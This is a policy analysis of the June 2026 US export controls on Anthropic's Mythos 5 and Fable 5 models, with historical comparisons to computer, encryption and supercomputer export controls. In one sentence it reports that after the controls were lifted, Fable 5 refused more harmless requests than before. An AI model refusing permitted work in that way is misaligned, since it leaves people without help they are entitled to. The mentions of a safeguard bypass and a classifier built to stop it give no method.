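- Government evaluators get early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They can test its safeguards as well as its abilities, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
- Anthropic tells the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and shares its threat reports before it publishes them.
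- Anthropic sets aside staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It works with the government and other developers towards a common voluntary standard.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not fully return. Although Commerce had completely withdrawn the licence requirement, an informal control remained, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when the other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could regain access. Anthropic had also accepted obligations that it didn't have on 11 June, and Fable 5 now refused more harmless requests than before. The government had loosened its policy a great deal since issuing the order on 12 June, but it ended the month with more control over Anthropic's models than it had the day before the order.

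### Repaired safeguards and new commitments

Officials attributed the reversal to Anthropic's actions. Lutnick announced that he was withdrawing the controls after BIS evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" implies that the risks had fallen since 12 June.

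There is a reason to believe this explanation, although officials might have given it whatever their real motive. While the controls were still in force, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the safety problem so that it could lift the controls and let Fable 5 return. *Inside the Whirlwind 24 Hours* reports that he also rejected the claim that the bypass was trivial. Events then went roughly as he had described. Because he gave the explanation in advance, the government could not have invented it after giving in to some other pressure.

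The order in which the models came back fits too. Commerce released Mythos 5 before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Officials had a different worry about each model. For Mythos 5, they worried about who had access. Semafor reported that the government thought some partners were too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A list of approved American institutions addressed that concern. For Fable 5, officials worried about the bypass, which Anthropic addressed by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic announced the classifier on the day the controls ended.

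The repair seems to have removed very little danger, which weakens this explanation. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code as Fable 5, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if its account is accurate, Commerce's own experts did not think the original safeguards were poor, and it is hard to see why a small improvement should have settled the matter.

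The commitments may have mattered more than the classifier. The administration had complained partly that Anthropic did not take Amazon's warning seriously. A week later, Trump praised the company for responding "very quickly" and "very responsibly". An unnamed US official told Axios afterwards that the controls "were effective [in] ensuring Anthropic worked with the administration". On this reading, Commerce used the controls as leverage and dropped them once they had worked. Some of what Anthropic promised was not new, since it had been sharing models with government testers for nearly two years, but it had now made these commitments to the Commerce Secretary under threat of another order.

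Cooperation also depended on personal relations. Anthropic and the administration had been at odds since earlier in the year, when the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that personality differences made the June clash worse and that Brown was instrumental in repairing the relationship, through several conversations with Lutnick and Cairncross. Lutnick had sent the order to Amodei but sent the letters relaxing it to Brown. The government may therefore have been responding to a more agreeable negotiator as well as to safer models. In that case, the cause would still be Anthropic's conduct rather than competition from China.

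### Chinese competition

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in two stages, both after the order. It began rolling the model out on 13 June, one day after Lutnick's letter, and published the weights on 16 June, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. SemiAnalysis also dates the public repository to 16 June. The release of the weights matters more to an argument about access limits, and by then Anthropic's staff had met officials at the Commerce Department.

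GLM-5.2 also took a few days to attract wide attention. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that it had "rocked the internet" over the previous weekend. Trump's interview had aired on the Friday before that weekend. GLM-5.2 therefore cannot explain why the government started negotiating, and it probably doesn't explain why the President softened. It could have influenced the letters of 26 and 30 June.

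Sacks, who was close to the President, used foreign competition as an argument in the week before the withdrawal. He said on the *All-In* podcast that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". He added that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down", according to The Standard's *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic*. He also wrote on X that America was in a global AI race and would depart from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported on 29 June. Sacks was no longer AI czar, but he co-chaired the President's council of science and technology advisers and kept his influence, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

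His shift of emphasis is the best evidence that GLM-5.2 mattered. In mid-June he defended the order, though he said the administration had issued it reluctantly. Two weeks later he warned against limits in general and used a Chinese model as his example. In between, however, the government had asked OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 back, and Axios presents his post on X as a response to that request. He may have accepted a temporary limit on one company with a specific problem, then objected when such limits began to look like a general policy.

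The order had made his comparison more favourable to China. He said GLM-5.2 was close to the "currently available" models and just below Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's best available model only because Fable 5 was switched off. Once Fable 5 was back, the gap to GLM-5.2 was wide again. Limiting access to the leading model reduces the visible lead over foreign rivals while the limit lasts, which makes the case for lifting it sound stronger.

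The officials who made the decision did not use Sacks's argument in public. Lutnick names no Chinese model in the passages that reporters quoted from his letters. Commerce's spokesman, Benno Kass, came closest when he said on 26 June that the department had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". He was referring to competition only in general terms, while praising how quickly the department had acted on its security concerns.

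Washington also knew about its Chinese rivals when it imposed the controls. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump put off signing an executive order in May because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. Sacks had said in June that the lead was only six to nine months, and Chinese open-weight models were already popular in many developing countries, according to Fortune (2026). Commerce still took the best American models off the market. If such competition forced the government to lift the controls on 30 June, it is unclear why it had not prevented them on 12 June. GLM-5.2 changed the competition only modestly between those dates.

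China was one of the reasons for the order. Lutnick cited Chinese military intelligence among the threats, and Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the controls to fears that people in China could reach Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never mentioned Chinese access when the two discussed the bypass. Within three weeks, officials had used rivalry with China to argue both for keeping the models from foreigners and for letting American companies sell them.

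The treatment of GPT-5.6 is the strongest evidence against competition as the main cause. OpenAI began its restricted release ten days after Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, when the Chinese model had been widely discussed in the industry for most of a week. Officials may have requested the restrictions earlier, but they didn't withdraw the request. If GLM-5.2 had convinced them that holding back American models was futile or did more harm than good, they probably wouldn't have held back a second one while they were releasing the first. The two cases are easier to explain if officials wanted to examine each powerful model before its public release and allowed the release once they were satisfied. Competition may still have helped to keep both delays to a few weeks.

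Foreign models could also have weakened the case for the order, which would have protected little if an adversary could get the same abilities from China. Anthropic did argue that these abilities were easy to get elsewhere, but its examples were mostly American. On 12 June it named one comparable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On 30 June it listed eight models that could write the exploit code in Amazon's report. Five were Anthropic's own, two were OpenAI's, and one was Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI; the list did not include GLM-5.2.

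Anthropic was therefore arguing that the ability was ordinary. This argument would have been nearly as strong if China had no AI industry, because a foreign intelligence service could have used GPT-5.5, which Commerce had not restricted. The one Chinese model adds to the argument by suggesting that the ability would have remained available even if every American model had been banned. Four members of Congress came closer to making the argument about foreign models. In a letter of 18 June from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked Lutnick whether other public models, "including open weight models", had the same capability and whether Commerce had evaluated them all against one standard.

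### Commercial cost and lobbying

The shutdown hurt Anthropic and its customers, and complaints came immediately. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public and had just lost its two best products, one of which it said had reached hundreds of millions of people. On Sunday 14 June, two days after the order, cybersecurity and technology executives wrote to Lutnick and Cairncross asking them to lift it. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* counted more than a hundred, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google. The executives wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders and put America's AI leadership at risk "without any real risk to justify it".

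By the end of the month investors were criticising the order too. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that government control over release dates was "hugely bearish", because a laboratory that can't choose when to sell its best product is worth less. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said the order contradicted the government's own programme to promote American AI abroad. His point was about competition as well as cost, because a foreign government that has seen Washington withdraw a model overnight has a reason to buy from someone else.

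It is unclear how much this lobbying achieved. No official gave commercial cost as a reason for the reversal, but officials seldom would. The pressure was already strong on 14 June and the controls lasted another 16 days, so lobbying doesn't explain why they ended when they did. It could explain why Lutnick spent those days on the phone with Anthropic and why Kass stressed that the matter had taken "just two weeks". Lobbying may have made officials want a quick deal without determining its terms.

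The industry was also divided. Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, was the company that alerted the government. Several investors and executives who spoke to Axios wanted clear rules rather than no rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported regulation but found it hard to build with "a moving target".

A lawsuit may have added to the pressure. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order, partly on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The first relaxation came three days later. Because the order's legal basis was so doubtful, Commerce had a motive to end the dispute before a judge ruled on it. Withdrawing the controls while reserving the right to reimpose them could keep that power untested in court, and in July Kessler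 was still telling Congress that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The lawsuit's influence is only an inference from the dates and the incentives, since no official has connected it with the withdrawal. The talks had also been making progress before anyone sued.

### Complaints from allies

Foreign governments and companies lost access to the models along with everyone else, and they had less say in getting it back. Before the G7 summit, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney cited the episode as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", according to The State of AI. Semafor also reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

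The summit, which both Lutnick and Amodei were due to attend, gave allies a chance to press their complaints during the negotiations. But those complaints don't seem to have moved the administration, because allies were the last to benefit. The letter of 26 June restored Mythos 5 to American institutions only. Four days later, the controls were gone, but Glasswing's international partners were still waiting for the government's approval.

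Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. This was more likely a side effect of restoring Americans' access than a concession to allies. Anthropic did not announce any new way to tell foreign users from American ones, and until it had one, Commerce could not return Fable 5 to the American public without also returning it to Canadians and Europeans.

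## When the same thing can be bought abroad: encryption and the foreign-availability test

In American export law, foreign availability means that adversaries can get a product comparable to a controlled one from abroad. Congress has told presidents to consider it since 1977, and it helped get export controls lifted on a class of personal computers in 1989. But the government kept restricting encryption software for years while foreign companies sold strong alternatives, so a foreign substitute has not always been enough to get controls loosened.

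### The argument in steps

The case for lifting a control on these grounds runs as follows:

1. A control protects the country only by keeping a product from people who would use it to do harm.
2. Those people can get a comparable product from a foreign supplier.
3. The control therefore no longer keeps it from them.
4. Domestic companies still lose sales because of the control, and foreign suppliers pick them up.
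5. The government should therefore lift the control.

Most disputes are about the second step, because "comparable" can mean nearly identical or just good enough. The third step is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a hundred groups want a hacking tool, and sixty would take the trouble to find and set up a foreign version. The control still stops the other forty. Whether the government should lift it depends on how that remaining benefit compares with the harm the control does.

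The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* (2009) describes a long dispute between those who put security first and those who doubt that controls achieve much. It lists encryption, fast computers and satellites among the disputed exports.

### The legal test

Until the early 1970s, American law let the government control an export whether or not foreigners sold the same thing, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1988). Congress changed this in 1977 and wrote a fuller test into section 5(f) of the *Export Administration Act of 1979*. It required the Commerce Secretary to keep checking whether countries targeted by national-security controls could get the same goods or technology outside the United States. If they could get enough, of sufficient quality, to make a licence requirement ineffective, the Secretary could no longer require the licence.

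The President could keep the control anyway if he determined that lifting it would harm national security. The Secretary then had to publish the reasons and an estimate of the economic cost, and the President had to start negotiating with the relevant foreign governments to cut off the supply.

Congress made the test more favourable to exporters in the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985*. Under the 1979 law, an exporter's uncorroborated claim was not sufficient evidence. From 1985, Commerce had to accept an exporter's written claim if reasonable evidence supported it and no reliable evidence contradicted it. Congress also limited the President's override to six months, plus another twelve if negotiations were making progress. If the foreign product was still available after that, the licence requirement had to end.

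The 1985 law also replaced "sufficient quality" with "comparable quality". A foreign product can be sufficient without being comparable if it is good enough for an adversary's purposes but much worse than the American one. This is often true of near-frontier AI models.

The detailed procedure is in Part 768 of the export regulations, BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. An item has to meet four criteria:

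- It must be available in fact, which means that the country in question makes it or can get it from a third country.
- It must come from a supplier outside US jurisdiction.
- There must be enough of it to make the control ineffective. For a controlled country such as China, this means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would not add significantly to its military potential.
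- It must be of comparable quality. It needs the characteristics that the US control list specifies, and it must resemble the American item in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability, service life and anything else relevant to the reason for the control.

An exporter can support a claim with catalogues, sales receipts or an independent laboratory's comparison of the two products. Once BIS decides the evidence is strong enough to open an assessment, the Secretary has four months to decide. After a positive finding, Commerce removes the national-security control or approves the licence, unless the President overrides it or there is a separate foreign-policy reason to refuse. When Commerce removes a control on these grounds, it also lifts the control on similar, less advanced items.

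Congress repealed most of the 1979 Act when it passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS has kept Part 768, which still cites the old law as its authority, so it is unclear how far an exporter could use it to force a decision. The 2018 law sets a looser requirement for emerging technologies. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, officials must "take into account" how these technologies are developing abroad and how controls may affect their development in the United States. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, officials must also consider whether controls would stop foreign access.

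A Secretary who considers a Chinese model but keeps the control has probably met this requirement. The same part of the 2018 law contains the power to impose interim controls that Lutnick invoked against Anthropic in June 2026. When four members of Congress asked him whether other public models had the same capability, he therefore had to consider the question at most, and the answer did not bind him.

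### The decontrol of personal computers in 1989

Commerce was slow to apply the test. By July 1987 it had begun 35 formal assessments and completed nine, which took 16 months on average, though Congress and the regulations had expected 90 days. Only two led Commerce to lift controls because of foreign availability, one on automatic saws for cutting semiconductor wafers and the other on a type of infrared laser detector. GAO blamed the difficulty of gathering evidence and Commerce's reluctance to publish a finding without the Defense Department's agreement. Commerce officials told GAO that Defense often disputed findings in favour of exporters but had never disputed a finding against them.

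Much more was at stake with personal computers. In August 1987, Lachica's *U.S. Mulls Easing 16-Bit Computer Export Controls*, in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Commerce was surveying the worldwide supply of foreign-made machines. American manufacturers had asked for the survey because they thought foreign supply had made the controls meaningless.

Nearly two years later, on 18 July 1989, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced a finding on computers like IBM's PC AT. Commerce had found suppliers in 11 countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* (1989). It also had evidence that factories in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies, were assembling such machines. Michael Liikala, a Commerce official, said this made it "silly" to oppose American sales to Eastern Europe.

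Defense Secretary Dick Cheney publicly disagreed the next day, saying the decision would give the Soviet bloc "significant capabilities they do not now possess". Current and former Pentagon officials worried that the Soviets could link large numbers of the computers into networks to help with research, logistics and communications. Their objection was partly about quantity, since a country that assembles some computers may not have enough to equip its army. But President Bush backed Mosbacher.

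The final order in August also allowed exports of laptops and a more powerful IBM desktop, because European governments wanted a broader relaxation (Lachica, 1989, *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold*). Commerce based the decision on its finding that Taiwan, India, China and Brazil freely exported equivalent machines. None of them belonged to CoCom, the group of 17 Western-aligned countries that coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc.

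The evidence that competition mattered is unusually good here. Companies complained about specific foreign products, officials investigated, and the government cited their findings as its reason. But the United States had also been the only CoCom member to object to selling these computers to the Soviet bloc, so it was under pressure from its allies as well as its companies.

The law also let Commerce act without the Pentagon's approval if it made a finding of foreign availability. The Pentagon had argued against the change throughout an 18-month review, and officials said that a formal change of policy would have needed its approval. Without the foreign-availability procedure, the argument might have continued for several more years, even with the same foreign computers available.

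### Encryption, 1991 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1992 the US government agreed with the software industry to give quick export approval to certain mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits. A machine that tests a billion keys a second can try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in about 18 minutes, but it needs more than two years for 56-bit keys and about 10²² years for 128-bit keys.

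American companies could sell stronger products at home, so Netscape, for example, made one version of its web browser for Americans and a weaker one for export. By then, strong encryption was already available abroad. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread to other countries over the internet. Nobody could recall those copies, as is true of an open model's weights today.

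In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended relaxing the export controls gradually without abolishing them. The committee wanted products with 56-bit keys to be easy to export, because they met most general commercial needs at the time. Later that year, the Clinton administration allowed companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing key recovery, a system that would let authorised officials obtain users' keys.

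In November 1996 President Clinton also moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, where the foreign-availability rules would normally have applied. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) kept those rules from applying, because he determined that these exports could harm the United States "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. He added that nobody could examine the facts about foreign products in public or in court without exposing classified information.

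The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign products when deciding on a licence, but did not have to grant one because of them. Clinton explained this in a letter to the leaders of both houses of Congress, and Part 768 still contains the exemption. The Bureau of Export Administration's interim rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control List* (1996), also imposed the controls on national-security and foreign-policy grounds. A finding of foreign availability removes only national-security controls, so encryption would have stayed controlled even without the exemption.

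Clinton did not explain in public why a control would still be useful when foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere. The control was probably meant to keep weak encryption in common use, not to keep strong encryption from every determined adversary. A foreign intelligence service could find a good product in Europe or write its own, but most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and American companies made much of that software. As long as the export versions were weak, a lot of foreign communication remained easy to read. A list of foreign alternatives is not enough to rebut this argument unless it shows that ordinary users were switching to them.

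The best-known list of foreign encryption products came from George Washington University in June 1999. Lance Hoffman, David Balenson and colleagues updated a survey that a security company had begun in 1993. Relying largely on information published by manufacturers, they counted 805 products from 35 countries, up from 656 products in December 1997. At least 167 used strong algorithms. The researchers also found 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products, and judged that foreign products were, on average, comparable in quality to American ones.

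The 167 strong products matter more than the total of 805, because weak foreign products don't undermine a control on strong ones. Neither figure measures how many people used the products. Some of the researchers worked for Network Associates, an American company that sold encryption software and would benefit from looser rules. Still, an adversary needs only one good product, so the argument would hold even if there were far fewer than 167.

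The government loosened the controls in stages. At the end of 1998, it dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger products to certain customers, including insurers, health companies and online merchants. In September 1999, it announced that companies could export products with keys of any length after a technical review, and the rule took effect in January 2000. Sales of non-retail products to foreign governments remained more restricted, and sales to seven countries that Washington accused of sponsoring terrorism remained banned. In October 2000, the government lifted most of the remaining restrictions on sales to the European Union and eight other countries.

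### What moved the government on encryption

Competition explains the last of these steps best. The European Union had already decided to let its own companies sell encryption freely to the same group of countries, and the administration said it was matching this so that American companies would not be at a disadvantage.

For the earlier steps, foreign products explain the pressure on the government but not why it gave way when it did. Foreign encryption had been on sale since before the 1993 survey, and Clinton had considered it in 1996 and decided it did not matter. The number of foreign products rose by less than a quarter between December 1997 and June 1999, which seems too little to have changed his mind. The Washington Monthly credits the Clinton administration's free-trade outlook with loosening controls on computers, chips and encryption. That outlook may explain why the administration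 was willing to side with industry against the Pentagon, but Clinton had also signed the 1996 order.

By 1999, Congress was putting more pressure on the Clinton administration. More than half the members of the House had co-sponsored the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have removed most of the controls. If it had passed, the administration would have lost its power to decide what to review and whom to exclude. By relaxing the rules itself, the administration kept some of that power. But the bill's supporters relied heavily on the argument about foreign competition, and one provision would have required the government to let companies export encryption hardware when foreigners sold something comparable. So competition probably influenced the administration partly through Congress.

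The government was also losing a lawsuit. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the export rules unconstitutionally restricted his speech. Clinton's 1996 order had tried to prevent such arguments by declaring that the government controlled encryption software for what it did rather than for any information it contained. The ruling still stood when the administration announced its new policy, and the court agreed to rehear the case two weeks later.

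The January 2000 rule also made it much easier to publish source code. The lawsuit explains this change better than competition does, because someone who gives code away has no sales to lose.

The growth of online commerce affected the timing too. Banks and shops needed strong encryption to protect payments from customers in many countries. The government's decision in 1998 to favour insurers, health companies and online merchants makes more sense as a response to users' needs than as mainly an attempt to help American software companies win back sales. Weak encryption had also become harder to defend. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days.

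Washington had also tried to remove the foreign competition by getting other countries to restrict their own companies. In December 1998 it persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But France and Germany moved towards freer use of encryption in 1999. Once it was clear that allies would not keep strong products off the market, the American controls were less likely to work. Foreign competition was probably necessary for the change, since the industry's case in Congress would have been much weaker without it, but it took several other pressures to turn that case into policy.

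### Applying the test to an open-weight model

Suppose an American company asks the Commerce Department to lift a national-security control on one of its AI models, and cites Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as the foreign equivalent. GLM-5.2 easily meets the requirement of availability in fact, because it was made in China and anyone elsewhere can download the weights. A closed foreign model would be a weaker example, because its developer could cut customers off.

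Z.ai would probably also count as a foreign source. BIS asks exporters how far the foreign product relies on American technology, so distillation and American chips could be relevant. But BIS defines a foreign source by the supplier's location, so a Chinese model trained partly on an American model's answers should still qualify.

The weights can be copied in unlimited quantity, but every answer takes computing power, and an adversary who downloads a model must supply its own. A customer of an American AI company also gets the use of the company's chips. This difference may matter to a military that wants to search millions of programs for flaws, especially in China, where computing power is scarcer. It matters much less to a criminal group. Each of AISI's simulated network attacks with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so $1 million would pay for more than 21,000 attempts.

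Comparable quality is the hardest criterion to meet, and whether a foreign model meets it depends on which American model the company wants to export. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, so a control on GPT-5.2 would be difficult to defend. Fable 5 was much stronger than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier in general ability, but it failed at the most serious Chrome attacks, so it is not comparable for the purposes of a control meant to prevent such attacks.

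How a control defines a model can also decide the result of the test. Under Part 768, a comparable foreign item must have the characteristics specified in the control list. If the list defined models by the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, a foreign model trained with 10²⁵ would not qualify even if it performed just as well.

The procedure is also slow compared with progress in AI. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and a foreign developer publishes an equivalent in July. If the company applies immediately and the government takes the full four months, the control ends in November. By then the company probably has a newer model, which has no foreign equivalent yet. The formal test would lift controls on models roughly a generation after their release, when the company has less to gain from selling them. An AI company that wants to sell its newest model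 abroad would do better to complain to the White House or Congress.

The test might not have applied to the Anthropic order, because Part 768 covers only national-security controls and Lutnick had cited other powers. In any case, the order lasted 18 days, much less than the time allowed for an assessment.

### Objections to the argument

A control can be useful even if everyone knows it will stop working, because defenders can use the time before then to prepare. Suppose software companies need three months to fix the flaws that a new model finds, and a foreign equivalent will appear in six. The foreign model's arrival would be a good reason to lift the limit, but it wouldn't mean the limit was a mistake.

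This objection justifies a limit only if defenders have access during the delay, which many lacked in June 2026, and use the time to fix things. The government must also lift the limit when an equivalent appears, which officials who like controlling releases may be reluctant to do. The 1985 law addressed a similar problem with an 18-month cap on presidential overrides, but a cap for AI would have to be much shorter.

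A general-purpose substitute may also lack the particular ability that worries the government. Commerce recognised this in 1989, when it kept strict controls on certain graphics workstations even if they were no more powerful than the desktops it was releasing from control, as Lachica reported. For AI models, this means comparing them on the dangerous task itself rather than on a general index. Such comparisons can also favour the exporter. Kimi K2.7 could write the exploit code that alarmed officials in June, so a foreign model well behind the frontier was an adequate substitute for that task. To justify restricting Fable 5, a government needed to show that the model could do something more dangerous.

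Finally, the foreign-availability argument applies only to restrictions meant to deny others access to a technology. The voluntary review in the June 2026 executive order also gives officials time to test a model and warn defenders. That time matters more if a similar Chinese model without effective safeguards is a few months away.

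## Control thresholds that rise as rivals improve: supercomputers, satellite images and model weights

A government can loosen a control by raising the threshold at which it applies. The United States did this with supercomputers seven times between 1994 and 2002. Cheap American hardware did more to raise the threshold than foreign competition, which officials and companies often cited. Later rules on satellite images and AI model weights were written so that some restrictions would ease as other suppliers produced comparable products.

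### Measuring a supercomputer

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. For seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops).

Exporters calculated a machine's Mtops from its hardware, mainly from how fast the processors could carry out instructions and how many bits they handled at a time. The calculation left out software, so two computers with the same rating could differ greatly in how fast they did useful work.

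From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Its closest allies needed no licence, while Iran, Iraq and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The disputes were mostly about the third tier, which included China, India and Russia. The thresholds below come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) and *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995).

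| Date | Threshold (Mtops) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Revised definition |
| October 1995 (in force 1996) | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in third-tier countries |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in third-tier countries |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in third-tier countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Third-tier countries |
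| January 2001 | 85,000 | Third-tier countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Third-tier countries |

Military buyers in the third tier at first faced lower limits of 2,000 Mtops from 1996 and 6,500 under the 1999 change. The government dropped the distinction between military and civilian buyers in 2000.

The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in all, but ordinary computers also became more powerful. Most new desktop computers in 2004 had ratings between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Many of them would have needed an export licence for China under the 1996 rule.

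### A lower and an upper bound

The Commerce Department paid for the study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart that it used to justify the 1996 increase. The researchers argued that a threshold makes sense only if some important military or intelligence tasks require a very powerful computer, some hostile country has the skill to carry out those tasks, and the government can keep the necessary computers from that country.

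These conditions give a range of defensible thresholds. Let U be the performance of the most powerful computer whose spread nobody can control, and F the performance of the best computer that the countries of concern can make or obtain for themselves. The lower bound is

L = max(U, F).

A threshold below L restricts machines that an adversary can get anyway. The upper bound, A, is the computing power needed for the least demanding dangerous task that still requires more than L. A threshold T is defensible if

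L ≤ T ≤ A.

If no dangerous task needs more than L, no threshold is worth having. The range also changes over time, because L rises as computers improve and the computing power needed for a given task tends to fall as programmers find better methods.

To estimate L, the researchers asked what makes a computer hard to control. Small, cheap machines that companies sell by the thousand through dealers are much harder to trace than a few room-sized ones that the maker installs itself. Machines that customers can upgrade are especially hard to control. In 1994 Silicon Graphics, an American company, sold a computer with two processors for $128,000 and a version with 18 for $1.2 million. A buyer could buy the small one, which fell below the export threshold, and later add processor boards without telling anyone.

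Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a machine becomes uncontrollable about two years after its launch, when many are in use and a second-hand market has formed. On that basis, they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and expected it to rise to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997.

The upper bound was about 7,000 Mtops, where the researchers found a group of military uses that included developing acoustic sensors and processing some kinds of radar images. Another group, which included detailed weather forecasts for military operations, began at about 10,000. So in 1995 the government could defend a threshold between roughly 5,000 and 7,000. But the lower bound would probably pass 7,000 within two years, or sooner if machines became uncontrollable after only one year, as the researchers thought possible for some models.

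A government that knows the range still has to choose a threshold within it. It can set the threshold near L to control everything it is able to control, or just below A to free more sales without giving up control of any additional dangerous uses. The researchers thought it might even give up control of a few dangerous uses if the market for the machines was large enough, though they did not try to weigh security against sales themselves.

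The Clinton administration chose 7,000 for civilian buyers, the top of the range. Its limit of 2,000 for military buyers was well below the bottom of the range, so by the study's reasoning a determined army could get around it. The military limit may still have helped by making exporters look more closely at who was buying.

The control had already lost much of its original purpose. Cold War officials had justified it mainly by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking, but the study found that essentially all the basic tasks in both fields could now run on computers whose export could not be controlled. Engineers had designed the F-22, America's most advanced fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 Mtops. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a follow-up study, found the controls still viable but much weaker. It had become hard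 to find an extremely important task that a hostile country was likely to pursue and that controls could seriously slow down.

### The criticism from GAO

GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, thought the administration had relaxed the controls on weak evidence. In 1998 it concluded that the 1995 study had neither shown that the machines were uncontrollable nor assessed how countries of concern could use them. It also found that those countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign suppliers.

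Goodman replied that his team had plenty of evidence but had studied the availability of American-built systems, according to a news story reposted by Nuri (1998). William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, argued that GAO had asked the wrong question. He said that even if American companies dominated the market, the government couldn't realistically control computers below a certain level without restricting sales to everyone except its closest allies.

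Both sides had a point because they were measuring different parts of L. GAO mostly looked at F, what foreigners could supply, and found little. Goodman's estimate rested on U, the American machines already spreading beyond anyone's control. GAO's finding therefore doesn't refute his lower bound, but it undermines any claim that foreign rivals were already selling equivalent machines without restrictions.

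GAO's objection about dangerous uses is harder to answer. GAO found that, except for nuclear weapons, the executive branch had not determined what performance level particular countries would need for military purposes. Without that, nobody can calculate A with much confidence. The government conceded part of the problem when it explained its next increase in 1999, as the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that the national security agencies had found no definitive line between levels of computing power.

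Congress had meanwhile made it harder to raise the thresholds. A 1997 law required the President to report on the foreign availability of the computers he wanted to release, their potential military uses and the effect on national security. A higher threshold for notifying the government of exports would take effect only six months after the report. GAO found that the July 1999 report met two of the three reporting requirements and that the January 2001 increase was also poorly justified.

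The increase to 190,000 Mtops in 2002 had the weakest evidence behind it. The President's report to Congress had predicted that ten companies, five of them wholly or partly foreign, would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. When GAO checked in May 2002, only one company, an American one, was producing such servers. Commerce had not formally studied foreign availability because, its officials told GAO, industry had made its case informally.

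The possible harm was also large. Computers at or below 190,000 Mtops could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that the threshold was determined by the market and the government's ability to control exports, not by the machines' military uses. In terms of the 1995 framework, the administration had based its threshold on a forecast of L and largely ignored A.

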